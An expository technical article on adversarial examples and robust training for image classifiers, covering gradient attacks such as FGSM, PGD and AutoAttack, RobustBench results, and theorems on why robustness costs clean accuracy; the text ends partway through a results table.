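# Accuracy, adversarial robustness and gradient quality in neural classifiers

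## Adversarial examples, robust training and what is measured

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes these parameters on labelled pictures until the network gets most of them right. The trained networks can match people on some benchmarks, but they have a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. Someone who knows the network can change a picture so slightly that nobody would notice, and the network then returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows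 a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after such a change.

A standard classifier is a network trained only to label unaltered images correctly. A robust classifier is trained to keep the correct label when the image changes slightly. Nearly all comparisons of the two use three public image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

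### Loss, input gradient and budget

A classifier computes a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a single number for how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability p given to the correct label y:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p

Here x is the picture and θ stands for all the parameters. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

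Training a neural network involves calculating how the loss would change with each parameter, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. The same calculation can be applied to the input image while the parameters are held fixed. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value would raise the loss, and the size of the entry gives the rate. An attacker can use the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value to fool the network.

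The perturbation δ is the list of changes the attacker adds to the picture. Its size must be limited, or the attacker could replace the pig with a picture of an airliner. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every value may move by up to ε. In the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), so an attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

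Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses this as its standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same pictures. For ImageNet it uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters what the picture shows. The two CIFAR-10 budgets aren't equivalent, because moving all 3,072 values of a picture by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times 0.5. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without their norm and ε.

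### One gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the input gradient into an attack that takes a single step. Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as its gᵢ:

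x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs of the gradient g to choose its step, and the estimated rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is instead the gradient scaled to length ε.

A linear classifier with two labels shows how such small changes add up. Suppose that it computes a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and answers "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input is a 32×32 colour picture, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To turn a cat into a dog under a budget of 8/255, the attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change moves the score by only 0.0003. But all 3,072 of them push the same way, and together they move it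 by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

Every cat picture with a score below 0.96 now gets the label "dog", while one with a score of 2 keeps its label. This assumes that no pixel is too close to black or white to move the full distance. In a linear model the estimate of the rise is exact, so no other perturbation within the budget causes a larger rise.

If random noise of the same size raises or lowers each value with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less than under the attack. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift the score by up to about 0.28.

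Goodfellow and colleagues show that changing each input by at most ε can shift a linear model's weighted sum by as much as ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n even though the budget per pixel stays fixed, so images, with their thousands of inputs, are easy to attack. In distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, their linear model had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.25. This budget is large, but people can still read the digits.

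They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are nearly linear around each picture. This claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. So the example explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail. The bending also suggests why a single straight step often falls short of the worst perturbation.

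### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)), x − ε, x + ε)

The inner part is a gradient-sign step of size α from the current picture xₜ. The clip operation then pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original x back to the edge of the allowed range. (The attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss.)

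In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) perturbed CIFAR-10 images in seven gradient steps of 2/255, starting from a random point and limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255. Without that limit, seven steps could move a pixel by 14/255, so many pixels reach the limit early and then stay there, or move back when their gradient changes sign.

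PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at different points but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that an attacker who relies only on gradients won't find much worse perturbations than PGD does.

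### Two training problems

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over labelled pictures. The first problem does not contain δ, and the MIT notes conclude that the fragility of standard classifiers is unsurprising because their training never required robustness.

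The second is a min-max problem, with an attack nested inside the training. For each batch of pictures, the computer first runs PGD against the current parameters, then changes the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating the perturbed pictures as ordinary training data when updating the parameters, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for deep networks, but in practice the adversarial loss still falls steadily. The method takes much more computation than ordinary training, since seven PGD steps mean seven extra gradient calculations for every update.

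A network's robustness depends heavily on which perturbations are used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues' network mislabelled 89.4% of gradient-sign (FGSM) examples on MNIST. Training on such examples, recomputed as the network changed, cut the figure to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained on these one-step FGSM examples learned to handle only that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

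### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and transfer

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest perturbation that a stated attack finds within the budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much robust accuracy depends on the choice of attack. All the rows below use the same robust classifier and the same budget, 8/255.

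| Attack | Model that supplies the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| FGSM, one step | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The first three attacks are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients. Often the attacker doesn't have the parameters, for instance when a company keeps its model on its own servers, but can build the perturbation on a different model and try it on the protected one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the usual terms: the surrogate is the model whose gradients the attacker uses, the target is the model under attack, and transfer is the success of the surrogate's perturbation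 against the target. In the last two rows of the table, the surrogate is a second network of the same design, trained in the same way from a different starting point. Even so, seven PGD steps leave the target 14 points more accurate than when its own gradients guide the attack. The surrogate's gradients evidently point in a useful direction, but not the best one.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

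A successful attack on a picture shows that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure for the pictures tested. Computing the exact figure is infeasible for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Mathematical certificates, which prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure.

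Because of this asymmetry, researchers kept announcing defences that stronger attacks then broke. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these failures to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. A fixed step size suits some networks but not others. When a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the predicted labels. This vanishing gradient is one form of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

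Their answer, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same procedure on a loss that divides the gap between the correct score and a rival by another gap between scores, so that multiplying the scores has no effect;
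- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, while watching the scores.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran them on 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in 48 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. One network had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0.00% against the second. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture about PGD was nearly right for that model.

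The measured robustness of recent models still depends on the attack used to test them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust ImageNet network with 71.0% clean accuracy, 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Shortcuts in testing also make a small difference. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and tested on a quarter of the images, and its figures were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's.

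AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, with no measure of how far that bound is from the worst case. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled other sets of attacks and tested them on 13 models they had not used to design those sets. With the most compute they allowed, they matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under ℓ∞ constraints and on 12 under ℓ2. The ℓ∞ margins were less than one point on a scale where 100 is the best result of all their attacks combined. Their objection to testing at a single ε seems more important to me, because changing ε changed the rank of nearly every model.

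On the same leaderboard, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026) reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best standard classifier. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked why this trade-off exists, since training on the hardest perturbations might be expected to help. How much clean accuracy is lost when the robust and standard classifiers share the same design? Does the loss come from the images themselves, from having too few of them, from the size of the network or from the training method? If people can act on the causes, how much of the loss can they remove? Robust training also changes the input gradient, on which most of these attacks depend, so it may change whether perturbations computed from one model's gradient mislead another model.

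## How much clean accuracy robust training costs

The most direct way to measure the loss of clean accuracy is to train one network design twice on the same images, once normally and once adversarially. Waseda, Chang and Echizen report this comparison in the conference slides for *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024), using a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, and CIFAR-10 images.

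| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.17% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 82.45% | 50.04% |

Adversarial training costs this network 11.7 points of clean accuracy. On the 10,000 test pictures, the number of mistakes triples, from 583 to 1,755.

The slides don't name the attack used to measure the 50.04% robust accuracy. In the paper, Waseda and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the slides' figure may come from the paper's other test, a weaker 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount in both the slides and the paper, 10 to 12 points, though the paper's proposed training method reduces the loss to about 6.

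### A survey of 186 robust models

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of standard classifiers to see how typical this loss of accuracy is. Robustness papers usually omit this comparison, so readers who see that a robust model has 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether robust training lowered it by two points or ten.

The models fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset, norm and budget. One of the datasets, CIFAR-100, has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes of 600 each.

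Bunzel compared robust models with five baselines. Four come from Papers with Code, a website that ranks published results: the best standard classifier, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one available in the year the robust model came out. The fifth is a standard classifier with the same network design as the robust model. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related design. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

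| Track | Models | Against the best standard classifier | Against the same or a related design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The best standard classifier on CIFAR-10 has 99.5% clean accuracy. Most of the robust models are WideResNets, an older family of designs that reaches only 95% or 96% with ordinary training. So several points of the 12-point gap come from the older designs rather than from robust training. Someone choosing a model will still care about the full gap, because they could use the 99.5% classifier instead. For the effect of robust training itself, the relevant comparison is between models of the same design.

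The median classifier is a poor point of comparison on ImageNet, because the 105 ranked results range from 38.1% accuracy, for a model that was given only a few examples of each class, to 91.0%. Comparing robust classifiers with standard ones from the same year makes almost no difference, since standard classifiers had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 in 2019.

The rows also don't compare the datasets on equal terms, because the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half the one for CIFAR. At 8/255, the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet might be well above 8.5 points.

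### Problems with the matched baselines

Bunzel counts two robust models with higher clean accuracy than the baseline for their design, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ2 and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that a model can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

The first is a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean accuracy. (The name means 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design.) Bunzel had no figure for a standard version, so used the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. That baseline is probably too low, because a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% in the same survey and the 70-16 is both deeper and wider. Bunzel counted only two models that beat their baselines, but two more ℓ2 models also exceed this one, by 0.20 and 0.17 points. None of the nine ℓ2 models compared with a standard version of the same architecture beats its baseline.

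The ImageNet exception appears to be a standard ResNet-50, not a robust model. Croce and colleagues list such a network at the bottom of their ImageNet table, with 76.52% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Bunzel's average clean accuracy for the 30 ImageNet models, 73.12%, is the average of that whole table, including the standard network. The usual published accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 is 76.13%, and the difference between the two figures is exactly the exception's 0.39 points. Without this entry, the average ImageNet gap grows from 8.5 to 8.8 points.

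On CIFAR-100 the error instead overstates the loss. Bunzel puts the top model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the accuracy of the WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and the top model is 5.6 points below that. The exact matches avoid this mistake, so their average of 14.0 points is a better estimate than 17.5, though it covers only ten models.

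Even when the robust and standard networks have the same architecture, the accuracy gap depends on who trained the standard one. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel's standard ResNet-18 has 93.02% accuracy, while the one trained by Waseda and colleagues has 94.17%. For the standard WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses 96.0%, while RobustBench lists 94.78%. Each difference is about 1.2 points, which is small compared with a gap of nearly 8 points but is a third of the average ℓ2 gap.

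Differences in training data are harder to correct for. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models used extra images. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images as extra data, and another 22 models on that track trained on between one million and 300 million synthetic images. A standard classifier trained only on the original 50,000 images might also have improved with the added data, so the measured gap may understate the accuracy lost to robust training when both models use the same data. Reports of whether standard models used extra data are also unreliable. Bunzel lists 91.0% as the ImageNet record both with and without extra data, but that result is from CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of images.

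Some of the 186 models are also barely robust. The smallest gap among the exact matches on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 2.18 points, belongs to a ResNet-18 with 1.35% robust accuracy. Three other models on that track have robust accuracy below 0.3%. Leaving out all four would change the track's average by less than 0.2 points, but it would remove what looks like the smallest loss of clean accuracy from robust training in the survey.

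Several figure captions contradict Bunzel's tables. According to one, every CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model has clean accuracy below 64%, but the average in the table is 87.49%. The tables are more reliable because readers can recompute their averages from RobustBench's entries. With the corrections above, the average drop in clean accuracy within one design is about 8 points on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 4 on CIFAR-10 ℓ2, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet.

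### The best robust models in late 2026

These averages cover models from 2018 to 2024, and the later models have much higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean for robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, the ten most robust models average 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best standard classifier. That gap is about half the gap for the track as a whole.

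Bunzel's most robust model in every track uses MeanSparse, a component added to a network after robust training. AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of these models. On CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, robust accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when testers used BPDA, a technique that here computes gradients through a smooth approximation of MeanSparse. The corrections in the four tracks range from 2.2 to 3.2 points, and another model now ranks first in each track.

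| Track | Top model's design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

All four date from 2023 or 2024, so the top of the leaderboard has hardly changed in two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which is not on the leaderboard, adds a classifier to the leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model. This raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The added classifier contains an abrupt switching step that obstructs gradient attacks, and its developer had to design a special test for it. After what happened to MeanSparse, the 2.3-point gain needs an independent check.

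Across the leaderboard, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the current leader beats it on both by a wide margin. Much of that improvement came with larger networks and more data. The leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the most robust entry without any added images has 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy.

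The training method also matters when the architecture stays fixed. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 from 2019 with 92.80% clean and 29.35% robust accuracy, and another from 2023 with 92.44% and 67.31%. Both are about two points below the leaderboard's standard version in clean accuracy, but the newer one correctly classifies more than twice as many images under attack. A third has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy, which puts it 1.1 points below the standard network in clean accuracy, but it was trained with 10 million synthetic images. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't fall by a fixed amount for each point of robustness gained.

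CIFAR-100 remains much harder. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking also includes MixedNUTS, which combines a standard and a robust classifier and has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is nearly 8 points higher than the top entry's, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower, so combining classifiers can evidently improve on the tradeoff that single networks achieve.

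### Robustness during fine-tuning

The comparisons so far are between finished networks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks clean and robust accuracy during fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on a large general dataset continues training on a smaller one for a particular task. The study used no adversarial training at any stage.

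The study fine-tuned ViT-Base, a transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures, on five datasets with seven methods, which ranged from updating every parameter to updating only the final layer. During the first 700 training steps, it tested the network every 50 steps against a 15-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

On Caltech-256, a set of pictures in 256 object classes, clean accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Robust accuracy reached about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The early rise is expected, because a network that classifies few clean pictures correctly will also classify few correctly under attack. The later fall is more notable because clean accuracy was still improving or holding steady.

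Robust accuracy fell more steeply on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pretraining data, it stayed fairly stable through the last two points of clean accuracy. It dropped sharply over roughly the last ten points of clean accuracy on Caltech-256, on a set of 200 bird species and on a set of dog breeds.

The fine-tuning method also mattered. Li and colleagues scored each method by the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it reached during training. BitFit, which changes only the constants added inside each layer, scored 0.21 on CIFAR-10, against 0.11 for full fine-tuning, which updates everything, and 0.06 for updating only the last layer. BitFit beat full fine-tuning on all five datasets. Compacter, which works in or around the network's attention layers, beat BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets. That is weak evidence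 for Li and colleagues' conclusion that harder tasks favour methods of this kind.

The budget of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, so even the 25% peak is weak robustness by RobustBench's standards. The experiment is useful because it shows clean and robust accuracy diverging within a single run, with the design and training pictures held fixed. Li and colleagues attribute the decline in robust accuracy to patterns in the new pictures that help predict the label but can be disturbed by a small perturbation. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they did not isolate those patterns.

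## Features that predict the label but fail under small perturbations

The images themselves may make the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for an artificial distribution simple enough to work through by hand, the evidence that makes a classifier highly accurate is the same evidence that a small perturbation can reverse.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

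Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, so it is weakly correlated with the label.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √10,000 = 100, from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays 0.03 in the direction of the label. The average is then typically three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

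An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06, twice η, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature, which moves each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. This change is small compared with the noise in each feature, but the average of the weak features is now centered three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so it predicts the label correctly only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can shrink the strong feature's magnitude only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change and it still predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

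### The theorem and its proof

A classifier might do better by combining the two kinds of feature, but the theorem limits how much this can help. If a classifier's clean accuracy on this distribution is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it, so no tighter limit is possible at that point.

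The proof has four steps.

1. The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The weak features of a +1 example then have exactly the distribution that belongs to −1 examples, and the reverse. On clean data the weak features point to the true label, and under attack they point to the wrong one.
2. On clean data, x₁ agrees with the weak features with probability p and disagrees with probability 1 − p. Under attack these probabilities swap, because the weak features have changed sides and x₁ has not.
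3. Let A be the probability that the classifier answers against the weak features when x₁ agrees with them, and B the same probability when x₁ disagrees. Answering against the weak features is a mistake on clean data, so pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ. Under attack it is the correct answer, so accuracy is (1 − p)A + pB.
4. The inequality gives B ≤ (δ − pA)/(1 − p). Putting this into the accuracy under attack gives at most δp/(1 − p) − A(2p − 1)/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, the subtracted term is never negative, and the limit follows. A cleverer attack could only lower the accuracy further.

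The conflict comes from examples in which x₁ and the weak features disagree. On these examples, the best prediction follows the weak features on clean data and x₁ under attack. They make up 5% of clean data and 95% of attacked data, which gives the factor of 19.

More training data can't remove the conflict, because A and B are probabilities under the true distribution and the proof doesn't use a training set. The limit applies even to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on clean data. For the numbers above, the Bayes classifier predicts the sign of 2.94x₁ + 0.06(x₂ + … + x₁₀,₀₀₁). It is right 99.95% of the time on clean data and less than 1% of the time under attack. Extra data would bring a standard classifier closer to this rule.

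Adversarial training avoids the problem by giving the weak features no weight. In a linear classifier, each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average score for the correct label but lets an attacker subtract ε. When ε is larger than η, the weight therefore lowers the average score under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained adversarially on this distribution with ε ≥ 2η puts all its weight on x₁, and so has accuracy p with or without an attack.

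### How far real images fit the model

The same pattern appeared when Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier used even pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by ε. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%. (The figures for the test images contain an error, since they put the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack above its clean accuracy.) Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training.

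If this account is right, training with a larger budget should rule out more features and lower clean accuracy further. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% for a standard network to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% for networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Mixing clean images into the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. These results fit the account, though other explanations of the trade-off would also predict that clean accuracy falls as the budget grows. On MNIST, training with a budget of 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy, which was 99.36% for the robust network and 99.31% for the standard one.

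The theorem requires p to be below 1, meaning that even the robust feature is sometimes wrong. People seem to be a counterexample for real pictures, since they recognise objects accurately and small pixel changes don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Other researchers argue that real image classes are far enough apart for a sufficiently flexible classifier to be both accurate and robust.

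### A condition for losing accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues designed their distribution to make accuracy and robustness conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives an exact condition for a loss of clean accuracy in a broader family of problems. Each problem has two classes of normally distributed data, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. The classifier is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Its input contains labelled examples of a new problem and one unlabelled example, which it classifies without any change to its parameters. The attacker can alter only the unlabelled example, within an ℓ2 budget.

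The condition is easiest to see when the noise in each feature is independent of the rest. Suppose that feature i has mean μᵢy and variance λᵢ. The classifier with the best clean accuracy gives it the weight

μᵢ / λᵢ

and the one with the best robust accuracy gives it the weight

μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Both classifiers answer with the sign of the weighted sum, so only the proportions between the weights matter. If every feature has the same variance, adding τ shrinks all the weights by the same factor and no label changes. If the variances differ, τ shrinks the weights of the low-variance features most, and some labels change.

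Kumano proves that, with unlimited training problems and examples and a deep enough transformer, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy if and only if ε > 0 and r ≥ 2. The number r counts the different variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Features with μᵢ = 0 don't count, because they carry no information about the class. (The proof also requires a budget smaller than the length of μ, since a larger one would let the attacker cancel the difference between the classes.)

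For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The second has a small mean but is reliable, so the most accurate classifier on clean data gives it 20 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. However, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of about 0.54 can easily reverse the second feature's sign, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.5%. At this budget τ is 1, and the best robust classifier gives the second feature only 0.4 times the weight of the first. Its accuracy is 86.0% on clean data and 69.2% under attack. If both variances were 1, the two classifiers would give identical answers.

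Real images would almost always meet the condition, because r = 1 requires exactly equal variances. But the loss could still be tiny, and real images aren't normally distributed. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on real images from classes not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop smaller than the typical variation between runs.

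### Whether image networks use fragile features

These theorems would matter little in practice if image networks didn't rely on features of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to test whether they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label:

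E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is also robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each picture:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but a small adversarial perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation. In a worked example from Tsipras and colleagues, an attack reduces the strong feature's correlation with the label from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training favours any feature that lowers the loss, including non-robust ones.

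Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to build new training sets. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they recorded the activations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the last layer before the scores. They then changed the pixels of a second, randomly chosen picture until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first picture's label. The altered picture should contain the patterns that the robust network uses. Its other patterns come from the random starting picture, so they are unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network.

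They trained new networks on these pictures without adversarial training and tested them on the original test pictures. The perturbation budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
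| Ordinary, pictures built with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

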